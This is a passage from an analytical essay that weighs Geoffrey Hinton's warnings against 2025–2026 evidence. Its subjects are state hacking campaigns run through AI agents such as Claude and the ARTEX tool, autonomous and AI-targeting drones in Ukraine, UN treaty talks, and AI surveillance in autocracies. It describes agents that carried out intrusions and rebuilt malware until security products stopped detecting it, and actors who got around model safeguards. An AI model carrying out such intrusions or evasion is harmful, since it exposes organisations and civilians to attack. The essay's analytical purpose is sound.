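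The disclosure drew criticism because it gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Anthropic published no code, no network records, no victims' names and none of the technical traces that would have let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruders. Readers therefore had to take its word for the attribution and the share of the work done by AI. It is also odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American service whose owner could watch them when they could have used Chinese models. Claude may have been better at the work, so this does not refute the attribution, but it is a reason to want more evidence.

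### The Russian campaign of 2026

A Russian espionage campaign described in Anthropic's September 2026 report has more outside corroboration. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that American and British officials attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July, Microsoft had published its own account of how the hackers reached some of their victims through hotel Wi-Fi.

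The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and companies that make military drones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" all of them, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the hackers' plans or early surveys. The hackers did steal email from at least eight organisations in one part of the campaign, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. They also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts.

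AI agents helped at every stage. They researched targets, set up the websites and emails that deceived victims, watched for successful break-ins and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also maintained the group's tools. When a security product detected one of the group's programs, agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it, then prepared it for use again.

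Defenders normally slow hackers down by detecting their tools, because skilled people need time to build new ones. Agents that rebuild the tools automatically save much of that time. Anthropic claims that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get round new defences faster than defenders can produce them. It does not report how often the agents succeeded or how long the rebuilding took.

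This campaign also belongs at the level of whole operations. People set the targets and reviewed the stolen material, as they did in most of the hacking operations in the report. The Chinese operators of 2025 had also approved individual steps, while the Russian operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. If the two accounts are comparable, people had moved from supervising each attack towards maintaining a system that carried out attacks.

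### A free tool for running agents

Both groups used Claude, which is how Anthropic found them. In October 2026 American security companies reported two more Chinese campaigns, both using ARTEX, a free tool that works with any AI model and coordinates a team of agents to test an organisation's defences by attacking them. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the developer, whom *The Wall Street Journal* identified as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, intended it for authorised testing. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse.

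The withdrawal came too late to stop ARTEX from spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers.

Microsoft attributed one campaign to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The hackers broke into ConnectWise, an American software company, and reached its customers through a backup service that had access to their accounts. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) quotes ConnectWise's chief executive as agreeing, partly on the basis of evidence available to the company, that a Chinese state-aligned group appeared to be responsible. Most of the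 group's attempts against other organisations failed, but in several successful ones it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

The three-hour break-ins in this case are better evidence of what agents add than the 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute that Microsoft counted. The break-ins required a series of different steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Simple programs have been able to guess passwords at high speed for decades, and nearly 98 per cent of the sign-in activity ended in locked accounts.

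The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike attributed the other campaign to a group it calls Vapor Panda. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies the models behind the agents as the Chinese-made DeepSeek and another commercial model. Over 11 days, the hackers targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, defence agencies and semiconductor companies, in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

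Estimates of Vapor Panda's success vary widely with the standard of proof. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the number of compromised organisations at about 140. That figure combines confirmed break-ins with ones in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed further activity at nine organisations after a break-in. The smaller number is safer to rely on, especially since CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

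The evidence that agents did the work is unusually good because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from a control server that the attackers sometimes left exposed. But Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike nor the news coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

A person still directed these attacks. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator in charge of a hierarchy of agents that shared what they learned and changed approach when blocked. In one intrusion, the agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for planning alone. Much of that was probably the same material fed in repeatedly, but even 1 per cent of it would be more than an operator could read in 11 days. The operator could choose the targets and stop the attack, but could not have followed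 the agents' reasoning in any detail.

None of these cases involves a Western intelligence agency. This is only weak evidence that Western agencies delegate less hacking to AI agents, because American companies published the cases.

### What most hackers use AI for

The state campaigns are extreme cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the users had Claude help them write malicious software, which is a single task. Only 54 users (6.5 per cent) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network, as Claude did in the Chinese campaign of 2025.

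Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because it adds these factors instead of multiplying them, an account can score highly even if nobody has identified a victim. The rise therefore measures how concerned defenders should be, not how much damage the users did, and better detection may explain part of it.

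The Chinese campaign of 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than some low-risk users. It differed from them in using a program that let Claude carry out one step after another. Across all the accounts, a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that delegation matters more than skill, though the score partly builds in that result because it counts the model's contribution as part of the risk.

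The 832 accounts are also not a random sample, because Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to analyse. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, notes that the most capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's models. The data end four months before the release of ARTEX, a program that anyone could download to run a whole operation.

### Official warnings and tests

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining tools such as ARTEX with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and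 more persistent.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping software companies find far more flaws in their products, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Finding a flaw does not by itself harm anyone, and the owner may fix it before an attacker can use it.

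On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been using agents against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October, in what it called "largely automated cyberattacks". According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work in the campaigns documented so far. The FBI named no victims and gave no count, and Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that it did not say who was responsible. The warning is therefore good evidence that delegation to agents has spread, but not that states are behind most of it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not distinguish attempts from break-ins.

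The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence" because American agencies now use that term for AI in general. Hinton uses it for something much more capable, a system that exceeds human intelligence, so the FBI's wording could mislead his readers.

A laboratory test shows more clearly what the most capable models can do. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had built a simulated company network and hardened it against attack. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

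KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the models had to find their own way through because the testers had not planted a flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". But the test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

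The result is consistent with the NCSC's view that attackers' tools offer nothing new, because the attackers the NCSC described were mostly using cheaper, less capable models. But it suggests what a government could delegate to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra if it obtained one without safeguards, whether by developing it, stealing it or waiting for open-weight models to match it.

### When small groups can do the same

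In an earlier forecast covering the years to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced hacking. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that AI had removed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals.

In one of its examples, agents run partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university took a month to report more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the software's makers. In another, criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters collected over 2,100 sets of login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a third, a lone political activist used stolen access to AI models to attack European parties, as CyberScoop reports.

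In 2025, the Chinese group had to build its own program for running agents. A year later, two state-linked groups used ARTEX, a program of the same kind that a single engineer had given away. Other attackers used ARTEX against banks in South Korea and Japan.

States still have advantages that AI does not provide. The Chinese operators of 2025 seem to have passed their access to other teams, which could go on spying for months. A government can also protect its hackers from arrest and use what they steal. An army at war can use stolen plans for a drone's vision system, while a student who stole them would have to find a buyer.

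The available figures still suggest that states are responsible for much of the most serious hacking. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which Horne said the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about three quarters were linked to states. But that year ended before ARTEX appeared, and the figure covers only critical infrastructure.

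The spread of these methods supports Hinton's third premise, since criminals, students and spies have all found it useful to give agents a target and let them do much of the work. It fits less well with the emphasis on powerful leaders. A treaty that persuaded every government to stop using agents for hacking would not stop criminals such as ShinyHunters. It would also be hard to enforce, because a skilled attack is no longer a sign that a state was behind it, so a government that broke the treaty could more plausibly blame criminals.

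## Are leaders giving weapons the power to choose targets?

Armies have more to lose than hackers when an AI system makes a mistake, yet some have begun to let weapons choose what to hit. In 2023 Hinton predicted that Putin would build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians and let the robots work out how. Russian drones now choose some targets in Ukraine, but they use simple software on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

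The prediction combines four abilities: flying without a pilot, homing in on a target a person has picked, picking targets from a category such as "truck" or "person", and planning a campaign. A weapon is usually called autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, so a weapon with only the first two abilities is not autonomous.

### Flying and homing

Most attack drones have needed either a pilot or preset coordinates. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links pilots use, and that pilots have become prime targets themselves. A drone can avoid both problems by comparing what its camera films with stored pictures of the ground along its route. Ukrainian officials found such pictures on the computer of a Russian drone that had struck Zaporizhzhia.

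Homing is now routine. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works in the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target in the video feed. Software then tracks a moving, high-contrast patch of the image and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. The software does not classify objects, so it cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

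All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have some AI of this kind. They reportedly cost about $300 each at first, and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link, while the better-known Lancet costs about $50,000. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. An earlier report by the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, had found neither side using AI drones at scale, but that is no longer true, at least for homing.

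Ukraine has homing drones too. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that Ukrainian units increasingly use drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

Manufacturers' claims are less reliable. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, claims that its upgraded version hit fast Ukrainian sea drones and that AI played a decisive part in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the available footage looked more like human steering. But a Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end, so the software may exist even if it wasn't used in the attack in the footage.

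### Choosing from a category

The strongest evidence that Russia has gone further comes from the V2U, a drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other way to communicate with an operator. They could still have been flying to preset coordinates, but they reportedly carried a neural network trained to detect objects in images and an Nvidia computer fast enough to run it in flight.

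CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. TechRadar also noted a lack of independent confirmation.

The evidence from the V2U's behaviour is weaker. In May 2025 seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision the drones made as a group. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

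A strike on 6 July 2026 is better documented. People had programmed a Russian drone to fly to a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall instead and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Investigators found an Nvidia computer and no antenna. The computer was unencrypted, so they could read the code listing its target types. Kramer and colleagues at *The New York Times* photographed the same kind of computer in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia identified it from the pictures. An expert at CSIS said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

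The drone was much less autonomous than the robots Hinton imagined. People made the worst decision in this case, which was to attack a civilian site. They chose the petrol station, and the software only had to choose which part of it to hit. A pilot watching live video might have seen Bubynets and turned away, but a pilot with orders to blow up a petrol station might not have.

Local air defence officials say Russia has been testing autonomous drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres. The reason is unclear, but the tests fit the earlier point that armies delegate targeting more readily when mistakes harm someone else.

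Ukraine may have used an autonomous weapon to kill people before Russia did. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The operators sent ten small drones towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. These instructions left far more to the software than the Zaporizhzhia drone's did. The account relies on a claim by a company that sells such drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, separately told *The New York Times* that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system.

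Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and the Bakhmut mission was reportedly a one-off. But *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, describes reported strikes around Mariupol in June 2026 by Hornet drones that locked on to targets without human intervention. The strikes could have complied with the rules if people had chosen the targets beforehand, but the article does not make clear whether they had.

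The Ukrainian cases suggest that jamming and a shortage of soldiers push armies towards autonomous weapons whatever their leaders are like. Hinton may be right that Putin "wouldn't hesitate", but a more scrupulous leader under attack may not hesitate for long either. This does not make the two sides equivalent, because soldiers at the front are lawful targets and a student at a petrol station is not.

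### Planning a campaign

There is no good evidence that any Russian or Ukrainian weapon plans a campaign. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a large drone called Grom that would command up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2024 Grom was still in development, and CSIS found no sign that anyone had used such a swarm. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

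The drones in use are therefore far from hyper-intelligent. A drone that looks for propane tanks does not set its own subgoals in any meaningful sense, so it is not evidence for Hinton's claim that such systems will seek control. But the deaths in Zaporizhzhia support his more modest claim, reported by The Debrief, that battle robots don't need superintelligence to be "very nasty, scary stuff".

### Software that proposes targets

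Many more people may have died in attacks in which software proposed the target and a person approved it. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. If the 10 per cent error margin mentioned earlier applied to all of them, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The officers said that, early in the war, the army had allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant.

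The army disputed this account, describing the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said it weighed the expected civilian harm for each strike. Whatever the system is called, officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name, which left most of the decision to the software. But people set the limit on civilian deaths, and even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed it.

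The United States uses AI to find targets too. The chief technology officer of its Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. The value of this check depends on how long the person spends on it and whether they can see the evidence, and outsiders can rarely find out either.

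Language models can help compile targeting information from public sources. Anthropic found an operator linked to Iran using Claude to write targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. The handbooks drew on ship and aircraft transponder codes, websites that revealed ships' movements, and the names of US personnel in the captions of military photographs. Anthropic does not connect the handbooks with any attack.

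In the case closest to campaign planning, a researcher in China built about 16 software modules with Claude's help for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Anthropic linked the researcher to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The software was a simulation that recommended plans to people, and Anthropic's account contains no evidence that the Chinese military adopted it.

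### Weapons builders who used Claude

In the case from Anthropic's report that most resembles Hinton's prediction, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude from mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones would share a memory and keep coordinating if some were lost, and each would carry a small language model to decide when to attack, observe or return. The design allowed the drones to choose targets, including from a category called "person", and to detonate without human approval. The team trained the image-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage and labelled objects as "enemy" or "friendly".

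The swarm existed mainly in simulation, though the team had loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that the team was not a Russian state body, and Anthropic could not verify the team's claims of funding from the defence ministry and other state sources.

The state might still have a use for the work. According to CSIS, the Molniya also began with volunteers working in garages, and the government paid to expand production after it proved effective in combat. A leader can get autonomous weapons this way without ordering anyone to invent them. Hinton's argument focuses on what leaders want, but here engineers are proposing to let weapons choose targets, and the state may only have to decide which designs to buy.

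The other cases concern weapons work more broadly. A cell in northern Yemen gave several copies of Claude separate jobs, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It test-fired the rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the cell had already built simulation tools that would work without Claude.

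In China, one user produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a weapon to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude critique each draft as a hostile reviewer. Another gathered public information on microwave weapons designed to stop drone swarms. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find ways round European trade controls. Drafting proposals and finding suppliers can take up much of a weapons programme's time, so this help matters, but none of it gave a machine the power to choose targets.

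### Would robot soldiers make invasion easier?

Hinton also argues that autonomous weapons would cause more wars. Briefly's *The godfather of AI says the tech is making war easier* quotes him as saying that what stops rich countries from invading poor ones is "their citizens coming back in body bags". If robots did the fighting, he argues, dead robots would come back instead, and arms companies would profit from replacing them. The argument holds only if casualties restrain governments, robots can replace most of the soldiers who would otherwise die, and the country under attack cannot use the same weapons to make the invasion fail.

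The political scientist John Mueller studied American opinion during the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total US casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much between 100 and 1,000 casualties as between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving casualties would preserve only about 4.5 points of support, while avoiding nine tenths of them would preserve 15. Robots would therefore do the most to preserve support for a war if they replaced nearly all the soldiers at risk.

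In a later study of American opinion on the Iraq war, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that people would accept considerable casualties if they thought the war was right and, above all, likely to succeed. So a government that lost only robots could still lose public support if it was losing the war. Both studies also concern a democracy. Russia has suffered very heavy casualties in Ukraine without ending its invasion, so casualties seem to restrain Putin much less than they would an elected leader. Hinton's argument may therefore apply best to powerful democracies, which fits his talk of "rich countries" but not his choice of Putin as the typical bad actor.

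Even an autocrat who can ignore grieving families needs enough people to fight, and drones that need no pilots would ease a shortage of trained operators. But the weapons now in use are better at destroying things than at holding a town, searching houses or running a local government. An invader that wants to keep the territory still has to send people, some of whom will die.

The third condition is the most doubtful. Hinton expects robots to be expensive to replace, which would favour rich countries, yet in the same remarks he says that drones costing $500 have already transformed warfare. Cheap weapons are also available to defenders, as Hinton acknowledged in June 2026. After years of calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, he told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had made the question "much more complicated", according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026).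 TechBriefly (2026) quotes him as saying, "Ukraine is surviving because of drones."

A small country that can make an invasion fail may deter one, which would reverse Hinton's conclusion. The war in Ukraine does not settle the question. Drones have helped Ukraine survive but have not led Russia to stop, and Russia has used the same technology to keep attacking. The risks are also unequal, because an invader fighting with robots risks mainly equipment, while the defender's people live where the fighting takes place.

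Some experts also argue that autonomous weapons could be more humane. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone with a camera could, in principle, recognise a school and turn away. Kramer reports the view that weapons should one day be required to have AI for this reason. The International Red Cross and human rights groups reply that such systems leave machines to interpret the laws of war.

Both sides could be right about different users. Better recognition helps an army trying to avoid civilians, but it equally helps one trying to hit a petrol station. Lower costs may also lead to more attacks. If an army halves the number of civilians killed per strike but makes three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. None of the evidence from Ukraine compares the civilian toll of autonomous drones with that of piloted ones, so their effect on total harm is unknown.

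### The UN talks

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, which gives each a veto.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations leading to a draft agreement in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the issue. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument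 on autonomous weapons*).

Despite that support, the talks ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a report in *The Guardian*, describes a much weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from both the United States and Russia. A list of bad actors limited to autocracies would therefore leave out the United States, one of the main obstacles to a treaty. The new talks also require consensus, so any objector can block the result again.

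Willing countries could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty. In 2025 five NATO members that border Russia announced they would leave it because they wanted to use mines for defence. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty, since the countries most afraid of invasion may be the least willing to give up a cheap defence.

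### The comparison with chemical weapons

In his 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Hinton offered the ban on chemical weapons as a model, though he admitted that it had not been foolproof. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of these weapons. Countries have to declare and destroy their stocks, and inspectors check that they do. By 2023, every declared stockpile had been destroyed.

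Syria shows the limits of the chemical weapons ban. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to strike. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectors found the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States responded by firing missiles at a Syrian air base, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in the Security Council. The convention removed most of Syria's known arsenal and helped establish who had broken the rules, but it could not make the Syrian government comply while Russia protected it.

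Autonomous weapons would be harder to control than chemical weapons. Inspectors can look for chemical plants and test soil for traces of sarin. The wreckage that Ukrainian investigators displayed in Zaporizhzhia came from a Molniya, a type of drone that usually homes in on a target a person has chosen. An autonomous version may look almost identical from the outside, and a government could make one by adding new software and a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups.

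Investigators could still look for evidence after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. But they could read that drone's code only because nobody had encrypted it, and a government that had signed a ban would have a reason to encrypt its code. A missing antenna would still be a clue, but it would not show whether a person had chosen the target before launch, which a ban on autonomous targeting would depend on.

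Chemical weapons were also easier to give up, because modern armies can protect their soldiers with masks and suits and have other ways to kill, whereas autonomous drones solve a problem that both armies in Ukraine face every day. Hinton hopes governments will accept a ban after seeing such weapons used, but the history of chemical weapons suggests this could take a long time. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and governments banned its use in war in 1925, but did not agree on a ban with inspections until 1993.

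## Does AI help authoritarian rulers take or keep power?

Armies want drones that choose their own targets mainly because of jamming and a shortage of pilots. A ruler facing unrest at home might want them because a pilot can refuse to attack. Whether AI strengthens such rulers depends on how much refusals have restrained them in the past and whether AI can replace the people who might refuse.

### Why rulers need other people

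To put down a protest, a ruler needs soldiers to turn up, police to make arrests, clerks to keep files and neighbours to inform. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the target. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed the next day.

Elected leaders can face the same problem. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out and had told reinforcements to hold back. The lawmakers voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

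Refusing an order often doesn't stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and the army went in under other commanders and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A single refusal matters most when others follow it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so a few visible refusals can set off many more.

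AI could weaken this check long before it can replace soldiers. A model can do some of an informer's work by reading intercepted messages and some of an analyst's by writing dossiers, as in the Chinese and Iranian security offices that Anthropic described. Each job it takes over leaves one fewer person who might have doubts or a relative among the protesters.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose one ruler needs 100,000 enforcers and another needs only 5,000 because AI systems do the rest of the work. Each enforcer gets a loyalty bonus of $10,000 a year. Each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the plans for a crackdown, whatever the others do, and the crackdown fails if a fifth of the enforcers refuse to take part. All these figures are invented.

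| | 100,000 enforcers | 5,000 enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of bonuses | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Chance that at least one enforcer leaks the plans | Over 99.9 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Refusals needed to stop the crackdown | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The ruler with the smaller force could pay each person four times the bonus and still spend only a fifth as much on bonuses, not counting the cost of the AI systems. But an opponent would have to win over only 1,000 people instead of 20,000. Each of those 1,000 would control far more of the state's power, and one of them might know how to switch the system off.

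The calculation also treats each enforcer's decision to leak as independent, which is unrealistic. Enforcers talk to each other, and a force of 100,000 has to recruit from much of the population, so it shares many of the population's grievances. A ruler who needs only 5,000 can choose them from one family, region or faith and keep them apart from everyone else. Being able to select and isolate enforcers this way may be worth more to the ruler than the money saved.

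### Unrest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI helps a government keep control. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between mostly local security agencies and companies that make face recognition software. They then compared local purchases with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, by quarter and by prefecture, the level of government below a province.

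Police bought more AI after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest, or about 18 more incidents, led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 more contracts. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only systematic evidence that AI reduces the number of enforcers a government needs. However, it is evidence about hiring and does not show that the new recruits were more loyal.

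The effect on unrest was harder to measure. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which police do not control. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have from 18 weather measures, including thunder, rain and visibility, and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

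A one-standard-deviation increase in AI cut the effect of those conditions on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, which counts against the possibility that the link between AI and less unrest only reflects better-run local government.

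The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. The weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the prediction depended heavily on what was happening elsewhere in the country. Police had also chosen where to install the AI, and those places may have differed from others in unmeasured ways, although past unrest and local politicians' career prospects did not explain the result.

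Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their data show contracts, not how police used the software, and news reports miss some unrest. Fewer protests do not necessarily mean a government will last longer. The Communist Party ruled throughout the period, so the study could not measure whether AI made its fall less likely. The data also end before police had modern language models, so the effect could be larger today.

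In the same study, companies that won a security contract after local unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. They were also more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of government. Repression seems to have helped innovation in this industry by giving companies money and large amounts of data, although economists have often expected autocracy to hold innovation back because rulers can seize a successful business.

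### Exported surveillance technology

A later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 deals, more than any other country, followed by the United States with 215. China's surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, compared with its exports of other advanced technology. American exports did not show this pattern.

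Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, while established democracies did not. Chinese police followed a similar pattern at home. Overall, though, established democracies among the 100 largest economies made more deals on average, about 18 each compared with between 8 and 9 for the other countries, probably because the democracies are richer.

In autocracies and weak democracies, these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and related institutions, but the AI may not have caused the decline. A president who plans to jail opposition candidates might also ban rallies and order cameras, and the elections would be less fair even without the cameras.

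*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* comes closer to isolating the effect of imported technology. It examined transfers from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to African governments. The transfers led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression in autocracies. They may have slightly reduced human rights abuses in democracies, though that result was less consistent.

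A later version of the analysis covered 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It compared each recipient with an estimate of how the country would have developed without the equipment, based on countries that had not received any. Digital repression again rose in autocracies but not in democracies. About 90 per cent of the money went to communications projects, which include ordinary phone networks, so the results are better evidence about digital technology in general than about AI. The study did not measure whether the rulers stayed in power.

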